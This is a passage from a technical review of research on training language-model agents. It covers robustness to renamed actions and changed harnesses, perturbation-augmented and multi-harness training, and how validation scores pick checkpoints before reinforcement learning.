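An agent needs this ability to use a renamed action, because it learns the new name from the prompt. The steady decline makes a late recovery look less likely in general, although long mathematical solutions are very different training data from agent trajectories. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, however, found a dip followed by a recovery on reasoning tasks, so studies outside agent training support both this pattern and a steady decline.

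Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning restored some of the lost out-of-distribution accuracy, but only when it started from a middle range of checkpoints (about 420 to 1,200 for Llama on the card game). The restored accuracy rarely exceeded the early peak.

### What could cause a recovery

In the toy model, greater task skill alone raises success under renaming but also widens the gap. If the gap narrows while original success holds steady or rises, $d$, the chance of following the new names, must have increased. In Lv and colleagues' random-identifier test, the ratio of renamed to original success rose from 72 per cent at step 400 to 79 per cent at step 800, so greater skill cannot be the whole explanation.

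Jin and colleagues found that between checkpoints 50 and 140, the Llama model became worse at converting jacks, queens and kings to their new values. Its arithmetic improved over the same period, so it found a correct formula more often when it did convert them. OOD accuracy rose overall, but so did the loss on the OOD answers. The success rate alone would not have shown that the model was failing to follow the new rule more often.

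Gu and colleagues attribute the database recovery to the agent learning what the actions do. If they are right, the agent should write the new name on its first attempt more often in later epochs, and the improvement should carry over to names that no earlier test used. Swapping the names of two actions would be a harder test, because an agent could pass it only by reading the descriptions. The slight fall in IR is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it.

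Later checkpoints may instead be better at using error messages. The wrapper supplies the correct name whenever the agent writes an old one, so an agent could keep writing old names and still finish more tasks by correcting itself sooner. Ending the run at the first wrong name would test this. If the recovery then disappeared, the agent had learned to repair its calls but not to read the list. This explanation seems more plausible for tasks longer than the database ones, which average only about four rounds and leave little time for repairs.

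The recovery may also come from a steadier reply format. The database test renames labels that structure the whole reply, and the malformed reply described earlier came from this environment. If early training disrupts replies with unfamiliar labels and later training makes them stable again, success will recover even if the agent's understanding of the actions has not changed. Counting malformed replies separately from old-name calls at each epoch would show how much of the dip came from malformed replies.

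The recovery might also come from the learning rate. Large early updates could damage the model's ability to follow its prompt, and smaller later updates could let that ability recover. A researcher could check this by comparing the success curves from a constant and a decaying learning rate. Each schedule would need several runs with different random seeds, which would also show whether the dip and recovery are real.

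Jin and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each of a model's weight matrices into a set of directions and a set of strengths. Restoring the strengths from the best OOD checkpoint to the final model changed almost nothing. Restoring the directions in the first 10 and last 5 layers of the Llama model recovered much of its lost OOD accuracy, though the Qwen model changed little. Swapping directions and strengths in the same way between the database agent's most brittle checkpoint and a later one could show whether recovery reverses the early weight changes or depends on new ones.

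## Experiments that vary the interface during training

Nearly every agent discussed so far learned each environment through one fixed set of action names and formats. If this causes the dependence on old names, varying the interface during training should reduce it. The most informative experiment would train two agents on the same tasks, one through a single interface and the other through several, and test both on an interface that neither has seen. It would also measure success on the original interface, because an agent that rarely succeeded there can show only a small drop on the new one.

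Lin and colleagues came close to this with Sokoban, though in a much simpler setting than the ones agents work in. When they varied the wording of the training prompts, the models followed instructions they had never seen and did no worse with the original ones. The puzzles had not changed, so the fixed prompt was probably the main reason the models had earlier failed with new move names.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning with the same tools

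A fixed interface might do harm only when the student also copies a teacher's exact words. The map service built by Lv and colleagues can help check this, because they trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on it with the same 12 tools. One copy imitated recorded runs. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with 80 per cent of the reward based on the answer and 20 per cent on the format. A failed tool call returned only a basic error code. They trained both copies until neither was still improving in the unchanged service.

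The table compares the final checkpoints. "Share kept" is success after the change divided by success on the original interface. Where the researchers changed one tool at a time, the figures are averages over three tools.

| Test | Imitation: solved | Share kept | Reinforcement: solved | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original interface | 82.3% | | 91.4% | |
| Synonym for one tool | 78.5% | 95% | 90.3% | 99% |
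| Random identifier for one tool | 65.2% | 79% | 86.0% | 94% |
| Familiar name, forbidden use | 49.8% | 61% | 68.7% | 75% |
| Medical service, all tools renamed | 59.2% | 72% | 87.8% | 96% |
| Error message naming a replacement tool | 57.3% | 70% | 89.1% | 98% |
| Lookups reversed | 39.7% | 48% | 43.6% | 48% |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning did better on every test and kept nearly all of its success when the tools were renamed. In the last row, the tools' functions change as well as their names. For example, a tool that found a place's name from its telephone number is replaced by one that finds the number from the name. Both agents lost about half of their success, so skill at following new names did not help them plan a new sequence of calls.

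Lv and colleagues also tested how the agents responded to better tools, by adding some that each did the work of two old ones in a single call. The paper's measure of calls to the new tools averaged 15.2 before training, 0.8 after imitation and 8.5 after reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained agent still solved 81 per cent of the tasks, because the old two-step route worked. A reader could hardly tell from its success rate that it was ignoring the new tools.

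Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Recorded successes nearly always show an action followed by a useful result, so an agent that imitates them gets little practice in reacting to failure. In one test, the service replied that a tool now required a setting of 3 instead of 2. The agent trained by reinforcement learning repeated the call with the new setting, while the imitating agent went on to look up an unrelated telephone number.

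The experiment does not isolate that explanation, because the learning rate for imitation was 30 times higher than for the other method, so imitation may have done more damage to the starting model's ability to follow its prompt. Both methods used one model and one simulated service. When Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both agents, they saw the same broad pattern.

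Reinforcement learning did not remove the problem either. In the test that keeps a familiar name but forbids its old use, the gap grew as success on the original interface rose.

| Reinforcement-learning step | 40 | 80 | 160 | 240 | 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original interface, % solved | 54.0 | 73.6 | 81.8 | 91.5 | 91.4 |
| Familiar name, forbidden use, % solved | 48.2 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 68.7 |

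Between steps 160 and 240, the original score rose by nearly 10 points, while the other rose by less than 3. A fixed interface can therefore produce a misleading success curve even when the agent is not trained to imitate a teacher.

Memorised names did not cause all of these failures. In one failed run, the new description said that the distance tool returned only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing the connection. The agent had read this description, since it mentioned the fixed distance, but it still sent the coordinates of the two cities and gave the result as its answer to a question about two other places.

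### Changing the recorded runs

Lv and colleagues' remedy, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), keeps imitation but alters some of the training runs:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{PAFT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}} \,\cup\, \alpha\,\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}$ is the original set of runs, $\mathcal{G}$ is the procedure that alters them, and $\alpha$ is the altered share, normally 0.3. The procedure makes three kinds of change:

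- It gives tools synonymous or slightly altered names and rewrites their documentation.
- It inserts an unexpected reply, such as a notice that a tool is obsolete, and trains the student on an action that recovers from it.
- It inserts an error that no available tool can get around, and trains the student to say that it cannot finish the task.

The next table shows the results on the forbidden-use test as the percentage change in success relative to the unchanged service, so a fall from 80 to 40 per cent counts as −50 per cent.

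| Training data | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs only | −67.7% | −53.9% | −51.3% | −50.4% |
| With PAFT | +28.6% | +5.6% | −2.5% | −4.1% |

The figures for clean runs match the detailed results for only one of the three tools, the adult ticket price lookup, which was the hardest at every checkpoint. The improvement for that tool is very large. Success with PAFT stayed within 6 per cent of the baseline at the three checkpoints from step 400 onwards, so the choice among them would matter much less on this test.

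Lv and colleagues do not report PAFT's success on the original interface, so its effect there is unclear. If they measured the changes against the ordinary agent's original score, PAFT raised success on the forbidden-use test from 41 to about 79 per cent at step 800. If they used the PAFT agent's own original score, a small loss could also mean that the agent had become worse at the original task. The gain of 28.6 per cent at step 200 does not prove unusual robustness, because the ordinary agent's original score at that step was oddly low.

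Of the three parts, renaming reduced the loss most when each was tested alone. At step 800, it cut the loss from 50.4 to 14.9 per cent. The unexpected replies cut it to 30.1 per cent and the unsolvable tasks to 38.9 per cent, although neither is meant to teach new names. All three together cut it to 4.1 per cent. Altering 20 or 40 per cent of the runs instead of 30 gave slightly larger losses, of 6.9 and 5.3 per cent.

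There is only limited evidence that this carries over to changes the agent never practised. Lv and colleagues generated the training changes without using the test's specific changes, and PAFT's renaming does not forbid familiar tools. However, the test that forbids a familiar tool gives its replacement a synonymous name, a kind of change the agent had practised. Lv and colleagues report no PAFT scores for random identifiers or the medical service, which would have been stricter tests.

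PAFT also raised the refusal rate on tasks with an unrecoverable error from 0.2 to 99.6 per cent. An agent that refused every task would do just as well, so interpreting this figure also requires the refusal rate on solvable tasks. The summary figures for reversed lookups are harder to use because they put the untrained model's loss at 8.5 per cent, whereas the detailed results imply 31 per cent.

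### Two earlier remedies

Chen and colleagues' Agent-FLAN mainly varied the format of the training data, and added negative examples that taught the student when not to call a tool. These changes did not make the student robust to new action names in the renaming tests, presumably because the reformatting barely changed the commands themselves.

Fu and colleagues' AgentRefine changed the environments too. A strong language model invented varied tasks and acted in them, and when an action failed, it had to correct the action using the error message. The model fine-tuned on this data saw the mistakes as context but was trained only on the correct turns. It scored lower on unchanged ALFWorld than models trained on that game, but its score varied much less when the commands changed. AgentRefine's training data did not include ALFWorld, so the lower score is not clear evidence of a trade-off between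 robustness and performance on the original game.

PAFT also trains on recovery, through its unexpected replies. Ordinary filtering removes examples of recovery. When Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected runs for training software agents in *Orchard*, one of their teachers, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, occasionally called tools that the harness did not offer. They discarded those runs, which kept bad calls out of the training set but also removed any examples of an agent making such a call and then correcting it.

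### A new harness changes more than names

PIPE changes only the names in an environment. A new harness can also change how results appear, how much of the history the model sees and the order in which it must work. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into five components: system prompt, tool interface, observations, context management and workflow. Renaming an action affects only part of the tool interface.

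The difference is visible in ClawEval, a test of everyday office tasks such as handling email. Its harnesses include ZeroClaw and OpenClaw, two open-source personal assistants, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. ZeroClaw lets developers register each tool directly. OpenClaw and Codex do not easily accept new tools, so *OpenForge RL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave the model instruction files that explain how to call each tool through a shell command. A model that moves from ZeroClaw to Codex has to find the instructions, write a command and interpret its output, even if the tool has the same name.

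A model can do much worse in one harness than in another even before training. Before Yu and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solved 32.5 per cent of ClawEval tasks in ZeroClaw, 11.4 per cent in OpenClaw and 12.2 per cent in Codex. A 20-point difference between two harnesses after training would therefore not by itself be evidence of memorisation.

Changing the harness can also raise a trained agent's score. Peng and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 200 synthetic assistant tasks and gave it three attempts at each ClawEval task. It solved 59.6 per cent of tasks at least once with a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and 73.9 per cent with ZeroClaw. The benefit of the better harness evidently outweighed any harm from unfamiliarity.

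Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, found that changing the harness altered an agent's mix of actions far more than reinforcement learning in one harness did. They sorted the agent's turns into types of action, such as searching, editing and testing, and compared how often each type occurred using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was between 0.17 and 0.35 bits when the same model worked in two different harnesses, and at most 0.003 bits between the models before and after reinforcement learning in one harness.

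### Training on one harness or several

Yu and colleagues tested transfer between harnesses directly. They trained one copy of the Qwen model on runs from ZeroClaw alone and another on runs from ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. Both copies trained on the same tasks, first by imitating successful teacher runs and then by reinforcement learning.

| Training harnesses | Tested in ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
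|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

The copy trained on ZeroClaw alone improved by 3.3 and 4.6 points in the two harnesses it was not trained on. This is evidence against the idea that training on one harness improves performance only in that harness. The paper's percentages are consistent with a test set of 161 tasks, which would make each gain only five to seven tasks, and chance could account for much of it.

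Training on ZeroClaw alone also widened the gap between harnesses. The model scored 20 points lower in Codex than in ZeroClaw before training, and 29 points lower after. But the ratio of the Codex score to the ZeroClaw score barely changed, from 0.38 to 0.37. As in the toy model, greater skill alone can widen the gap in points. The ratio for OpenClaw fell slightly more, from 0.35 to 0.32.

Adding OpenClaw and Codex to the training helped far more in those two harnesses, especially in Codex. This gain comes from practice, since the second copy had trained in every harness in this comparison. Its success in ZeroClaw was 2.5 points higher than after training on ZeroClaw alone, although a difference of that size could be chance.

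Bai and colleagues designed a better test of variety. They wrote three versions of each of their five components, giving $3^5 = 243$ possible harnesses. The versions of the tool interface, for example, use different naming conventions and call formats. They trained on 18 of these harnesses, chosen so that for any two components, every pair of versions appeared equally often. Any two components have nine such pairs, so the size of a balanced set must be a multiple of nine. A balanced set also needs at least $1 + 5(3-1) = 11$ harnesses, so 18 is the smallest possible size.

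For each task, they picked one of the 18 at random and paired it with its nearest neighbour, the one that differed from it in the fewest components. They compared this with reinforcement learning in a single harness for the same 300 steps. They used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, and two common algorithms, GRPO and PPO. The final test included 18 held-out combinations and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which none of these models had used in training. The table averages the success rates on three benchmarks.

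| Model and algorithm | Held-out combinations: one harness → 18 | Claude Code: untrained | One harness | 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 31.1 → 40.9 | 24.5 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| 4B, PPO | 35.1 → 38.7 | 24.5 | 32.7 | 35.2 |
| 30B, GRPO | 39.1 → 44.4 | 32.0 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| 30B, PPO | 36.3 → 41.1 | 32.0 | 36.4 | 42.6 |

The results for held-out combinations overstate how much varied training helps with new interfaces. Every component version in those combinations could appear in the 18 training harnesses. The agent trained on all 18 therefore only had to handle familiar parts in new combinations, while most of those parts were new to the agent trained on one harness.

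On Claude Code, which was new to both agents, training on 18 harnesses beat training on one by 2.5 to 8.6 points. Training on one harness still beat no training on average in all four rows, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' result. But with GRPO, training on one harness lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's Claude Code score on one benchmark from 6.8 to 5.8 per cent, while training on 18 raised it to 14.8.

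These results are the best evidence here that training in a single harness limits transfer. They do not show how much of the limit comes from names, because the 18 harnesses also vary the prompts, observations, context and workflow. The comparison covers only harnesses that were new to the agents, so it does not show how variety affects success in the original harness. Bai and colleagues also report that their structured variety transferred better to Claude Code than training on OpenClaw alone, so one complicated harness does not replace several different ones.

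### When several harnesses add little

Le and colleagues found almost no transfer. They further trained a Qwen3-8B model that they had already fine-tuned, using 5,543 recorded attempts to fix software bugs from four harnesses (Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent). They then tested the model in those four harnesses and in a minimal fifth one that it had never used.

They also asked whether the method of comparing rewards across harnesses matters. GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, a number that determines whether training makes its actions more or less likely:

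$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group are $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Le and colleagues trained one model with a separate group for each task in each harness, and another with one group per task that pooled attempts from all four harnesses.

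Suppose every attempt at a task succeeds in OpenHands and every attempt fails in Aider. With separate groups, $r$ always equals $\mu$, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those rewards. Pooling the groups makes the OpenHands actions more likely and the Aider actions less likely. That uses more of the data, but it could reward habits that work only in OpenHands.

| Change in success rate | Four training harnesses | Unseen harness |
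|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | +0.48 points | −0.03 points |
| Pooled groups | +0.77 points | +0.13 points |

On the unseen harness, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for both methods include zero. The gain from pooling is also uncertain on the training harnesses, where its 99 per cent interval runs from −0.21 to +1.75 points. Success differed much more between harnesses, averaging 2.1 per cent in Aider and 9.3 per cent in OpenHands across all the models tested.

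This is weak evidence against training on several harnesses, because the training barely improved the agent anywhere, so there was almost nothing to transfer. Le and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a single harness, so their results cannot show whether variety helped or hurt. They trained mostly on a fixed set of recorded attempts, whereas Bai and colleagues' agents kept acting in their harnesses as they learned. Le and colleagues refreshed the recordings once with new attempts by a partly trained model, but success in the unseen harness rose by 0.13 points, well within the margin of error.

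The two studies also used different tasks, models and numbers of harnesses, so it is unclear why their results differ. Running Bai and colleagues' comparison on software bugs, with one harness and with four, would show whether the small gains came from the tasks or from replaying old attempts. Testing each agent in its original harness as well would show whether training with a variety of harnesses makes it perform worse there.

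## Studies of how well validation scores pick a checkpoint

The agent studies described so far did not test whether scores under renamed actions help choose a better checkpoint. The closest evidence comes from research on how often the ordinary scores, validation loss and task success, lead to a good one.

### Validation loss against the quality of the output

The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss may not be the best one. The InstructGPT paper (2022), which introduced OpenAI's early instruction-following model, found that loss and output quality diverged during fine-tuning and chose checkpoints with a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. LIMA (2023), which fine-tuned a model on a small set of carefully chosen examples, found that held-out loss rose while the answers kept improving, so it chose checkpoints using a small development set.

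*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia passages. The researchers saved a checkpoint after each epoch and tested it on 3,000 questions. The table shows the percentage answered correctly in four seven-epoch runs, which differ in the number of teacher trajectories per training question.

| Trajectories per question | Epoch 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
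|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| 3 | 48.6 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 53.9 |

Validation loss reached its minimum after about one epoch and then rose, while success always peaked at epoch 3 or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have lowered success by between 2.1 and 6.7 points (median 3.9). A likely reason is that the loss heavily penalises confidence in a token the teacher did not write, even when the student's choice works just as well.

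Across the twelve runs, which lasted three, five or seven epochs, keeping the last checkpoint instead of the highest-scoring one would have lowered the score by 0.3 points on average and by at most 1.2. The last checkpoint had the best score or tied for it in six runs. The 95 per cent interval around each score extends nearly 2 points either way, so even the largest shortfall could be due to chance. In all 15 ALFWorld runs, the highest-scoring of 16 checkpoints came from the second half of training.

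Very long training makes the last checkpoint a riskier choice. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on easy ALFWorld tasks for 50 epochs. Validation loss was typically lowest within the first few epochs. Success rates could keep rising until much later, on both easy and hard tasks, but they dropped sharply at some late checkpoints.

The evidence for using validation loss is weaker. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) defends it for coding agents because four models ranked in the same order by loss and by how closely the text of their first action matched the teacher's. But text overlap also measures agreement with the teacher, so it was unlikely to rank the models differently. Picking the right file is closer to success, and the fine-tuned models' results on that measure did not strictly follow their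 loss.

### Three claims about a selection rule

A selection rule can beat validation loss because it picks unusually good checkpoints, or only because validation loss picks bad ones. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) separate these possibilities in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They take the checkpoints from completed training runs and vary only the selection rule and the amount of validation data it uses.

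Their main analysis covers 60 runs on mathematics problems, from 19 combinations of model, task and training settings. The models have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and each run offers 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. The rules are:

- **Generated accuracy:** each checkpoint answers the validation questions, and the rule keeps the one with the most correct answers.
- **Checkpoint agreement:** the rule finds the most common answer to each question across all checkpoints, then keeps the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. It needs no answer key.
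- **Validation loss:** the rule keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the reference solutions.

Chang and colleagues apply each rule to 32, 64, 128 and 256 validation examples, and then to the full set of 305 to 313. Each larger set includes the smaller ones. They repeat the procedure with 200 random orderings of the examples and score every chosen checkpoint on separate test questions.

Let $G_r(n)$ be the average test accuracy of the checkpoint that rule $r$ picks with $n$ examples, minus the accuracy of the last checkpoint in the same run. Two further quantities follow from it:

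$$D_r = G_r(\text{full}) - G_r(32), \qquad H_r = G_r(\text{full}) - G_{\text{loss}}(\text{full})$$

A positive $D_r$ means more validation data improves the rule's choice of checkpoint. A positive $H_r$ means the rule beats validation loss, and a positive $G_r$ means it beats keeping the last checkpoint. A rule can improve with more data and beat validation loss but still not beat keeping the last checkpoint.

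This happened with generated accuracy, whose $G$ rose from −0.31 points with 32 examples to +0.01 with the full set, a gain of 0.32 points. Validation loss had a $G$ of −0.70, so generated accuracy beat it by 0.71 points. The 95 per cent intervals for both gains exclude zero, but the interval for the 0.01-point gain over the last checkpoint runs from −0.33 to +0.35. Generating and marking answers therefore avoided the accuracy lost by choosing on validation loss, but keeping the last checkpoint would have given about the same accuracy without that work.

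| Tasks and rule | Gain from more data ($D$) | Gain over loss ($H$) | Gain over last checkpoint ($G$), with interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, generated accuracy | +0.32 | +0.71 | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) |
| Mathematics, agreement | +0.29 | +0.85 | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) |
| Mathematics, loss | +0.05 | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
| Commonsense, generated accuracy | +0.87 | +1.05 | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
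| Commonsense, agreement | +0.27 | +1.08 | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
| Commonsense, loss | +0.42 | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

The commonsense rows come from 12 new runs with up to 1,024 validation questions. They are stronger evidence than the mathematics analysis, which reuses existing runs, because Chang and colleagues fixed the procedure before training and the checkpoint choices before looking at the test results. A third analysis used 12 existing runs and 1,024 distinct school mathematics problems. Extra validation data again improved the checkpoints chosen by generated accuracy, by 0.40 points, but the intervals for this method's gains over validation loss and over the last checkpoint both included zero.

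An interval that includes zero does not prove that two rules are equally good. The averages also hide differences between settings. Choosing by generated accuracy did better than taking the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 mathematics combinations and worse in the other 10. To pick the better rule, a developer would need to know in advance which kind of run they had.

The training setup may have favoured the last checkpoint. Most runs made only about three passes through fewer than 2,700 examples, so performance had little time to deteriorate late in training. The learning rate also fell steadily, so the last checkpoint came after a period of small updates. Choosing a checkpoint by validation score might help more in a longer run, or in one with a constant learning rate.

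These tasks all have short answers that a program can check, and the tests use familiar question formats. The models do not call tools, and nothing is renamed. The results therefore do not show whether choosing a checkpoint by its success with renamed actions would be better than keeping the last checkpoint.

Selection could matter more when the rules or interface are unfamiliar, because checkpoints can differ more there than on a familiar test. In the card game that Jin and colleagues studied, accuracy under new rules peaked early, so the last checkpoint was a poor choice. In Lv and colleagues' map service, the last of four checkpoints had the highest average success both when names were replaced with synonyms and when they were replaced with random identifiers, so a developer who kept it without considering those scores would have lost nothing.

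Checkpoint agreement seems to be an unsafe rule for detecting memorised names. If most checkpoints in a run output "click" when the prompt offers only "press", the most common action is wrong, and the rule favours the checkpoints that make this error.

### Same-item optimism

The checkpoint with the highest validation score usually got that score partly by luck. That luck doesn't carry over to new questions, so the score overstates how good the checkpoint is. Chang and colleagues call this same-item optimism and measure it by splitting the test questions in half. They pick the most accurate checkpoint on one half, then compare its lead over the last checkpoint on that half with its lead on the other half.

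| Rule | Lead on the half used for selection | Lead on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | +1.33 points | +0.05 points |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.28 points | −0.03 points |

The figures are averages over 75 runs, each with 200 different splits of the questions. Nearly all of the apparent gain from choosing the most accurate checkpoint disappeared on questions that were not used to choose it. Choosing by agreement never uses the correct answers, but it showed a smaller version of the same effect because the choice still adapts to the particular questions.

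The gap between the best and worst checkpoints on a success curve can overstate the benefit of selecting a checkpoint. In these 75 runs, the median gap was 3.5 points, but the best checkpoint on the full test set beat the last one by only 0.97 points on average. Even that figure is optimistic, because the same questions were used to pick the best checkpoint and to measure its lead.

In agent training, Vattikonda and colleagues report success on the same task instances they used to choose the checkpoint. Smoothing the curve should reduce the resulting upward bias but may not remove it. Their scores on entirely new tasks are a fairer test because those tasks did not influence the choice of checkpoint. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* uses separate questions, and in ALFWorld separate games, for selection and for the final test. A developer who selects by success under one set of new action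 names would likewise need a different set for the final test.

### Choosing a starting point for reinforcement learning

Many developers fine-tune a model only to prepare it for reinforcement learning. They need the checkpoint that will perform best after reinforcement learning, which may not be the one that performs best before it. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned many versions of the same models on mathematical solutions, trained each version further by reinforcement learning, and compared the scores before and after.

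The version that scored higher before reinforcement learning was often worse afterwards. Fine-tuning for eight epochs instead of two on the same data gave a better model before reinforcement learning but a worse one after it. Before reinforcement learning, a Llama model trained on more varied, unrepeated examples scored about 5 points lower than one trained on repeated examples, but it scored about 6 points higher afterwards. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the early score quickly but lowered the final one.

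Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is loss on held-out solutions. The other is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the score is the average over all problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts. Its pass@1, the ordinary success rate, is 1.6 per cent, but its pass@64 is about 69 per cent. This matters because GRPO, which they used for reinforcement learning, needs at least one success on a problem to learn from it.

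The next table shows the rank correlation between each predictor and the final result, where 1 means the predictor ranks the models in the same order as the final result.

| What varied in fine-tuning | Predictor | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| | Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| | Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Which examples | Pass@1 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
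| | Pass@64 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The second comparison excludes held-out loss because the loss also reflects how much each training set resembles the validation set. For Mistral, held-out loss was the best single predictor of the size of the final score as well as the order. It explained 79 per cent of the variation, compared with 57 per cent for pass@64 and 29 per cent for pass@1.

This can be consistent with the evidence that validation loss is a poor way to choose a checkpoint, because the goals differ. A model can become overconfident in one way of writing a solution, which raises its held-out loss, and still get the answer right on its first attempt. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, so this overconfidence may hinder it even when the current success rate is unaffected. Kang and colleagues therefore use the loss to rule out models that have both a high loss and a low score, then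 rank the rest by pass@64.

Each correlation is based on only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models, and the final scores are the best from several reinforcement learning runs and checkpoints, which may inflate them somewhat. The results for Qwen3-4B are less clear, since its scores after fine-tuning often seemed unrelated to its final ones. All the tasks are mathematics, and Kang and colleagues leave agents to later work. Pass@64 would also take a lot of compute for an agent. One attempt at each of AgentBench's WebShop tasks takes about 1,000 model calls, so 64 attempts would take about 64,000 calls per checkpoint.

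Neither predictor can detect memorised action names if the developer computes it on the original interface, for the same reason that ordinary success cannot. Pass@64 on a renamed interface might be more informative. An agent that writes the new name only occasionally would have a low success rate but might have a high pass@64, and reinforcement learning could build on those rare successes. None of these studies measured pass@64 on a renamed interface.

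### When to switch

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises switching from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning once the fine-tuning loss flattens and further steps bring no improvement. It also warns that a smooth curve shows only that the model can imitate its examples. The results are more complicated in experiments that start reinforcement learning from several checkpoints.

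Vattikonda and colleagues trained web agents on MiniWoB++, a collection of short browser tasks such as picking a date or filling in a form, and switched from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning at different points. Switching early, but not immediately, gave the most success for the computation used. The combined method matched the best result of fine-tuning alone with about 6 exaFLOPs (6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) instead of 11. On new tasks, the agent's success rate was 63.3 per cent with both methods, compared with 56.7 per cent with fine-tuning alone and 43.5 per cent with reinforcement learning alone.

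Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* that longer fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped, up to a point. They invented biographies and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on two separate skills, recalling facts from the biographies and finding facts in a passage. They then used reinforcement learning on questions that require both skills. For example, a passage names a newspaper's chief editor, and the model must recall who that editor's business partner is.

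One study started reinforcement learning from checkpoints at different steps. Final accuracy was poor from the 1,000-step checkpoint, rose sharply from the 2,000-step one, and peaked at about 3,000 steps. At 4,000 steps it had levelled off without falling, although the training loss had dropped from about 0.05 to 0.0004 and the model had nearly memorised its training data.

| | Web agents | Invented biographies |
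|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
| What fine-tuning teaches | How a larger model completes browser tasks | New facts, and how to find facts in a passage |
| What reinforcement learning practises | Browser tasks | Questions that combine the two skills |
| Basis of comparison | Success for a given amount of computation | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
| Best time to switch | Early, but not at once | About step 3,000, with no loss by step 4,000 |

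The settings explain much of the difference. Llama could already complete about a third of the browser tasks before training, so reinforcement learning soon had successes to reward. The Qwen model could not give the name of an invented person's business partner until fine-tuning had taught it, because trial and error would not reveal a missing fact. The web study also counts the compute used to run the 70-billion-parameter teacher, so each further stretch of fine-tuning adds substantially to the total. Switching to reinforcement learning later could look worse on that measure even if the resulting agent were eventually just as good.

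The early score was also misleading in the biography experiment, where what the fine-tuning taught mattered more than the score when reinforcement learning began. A model fine-tuned directly on a share of the combined questions correctly answered 71.9 per cent of questions of familiar types before reinforcement learning and 79.3 per cent after it. The model that had learned the two skills separately rose from 26.8 to 82.0 per cent. On questions with kinds of relationship absent from the training questions, the second model reached 50.5 per cent and the first reached 33.1 per cent.

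In some settings, fine-tuning for too long makes the model worse. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to run Python code while solving mathematics problems. Early in fine-tuning, the model called the tool often but with little benefit, and its accuracy fell. Later the calls became useful and accuracy rose, until the model began to copy incidental features of the teacher's runs, such as their length.

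Cheng, Zhang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the models at epochs 1, 8 and 16. Training collapsed from epochs 1 and 16, although the epoch-16 model initially had a higher success rate than the epoch-8 model. Part of the problem was that the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them assigned somewhat different probabilities to the same text. This mismatch was about five times larger for the epoch-16 model. The team therefore chooses the starting point by success within several attempts and by the length of the runs.

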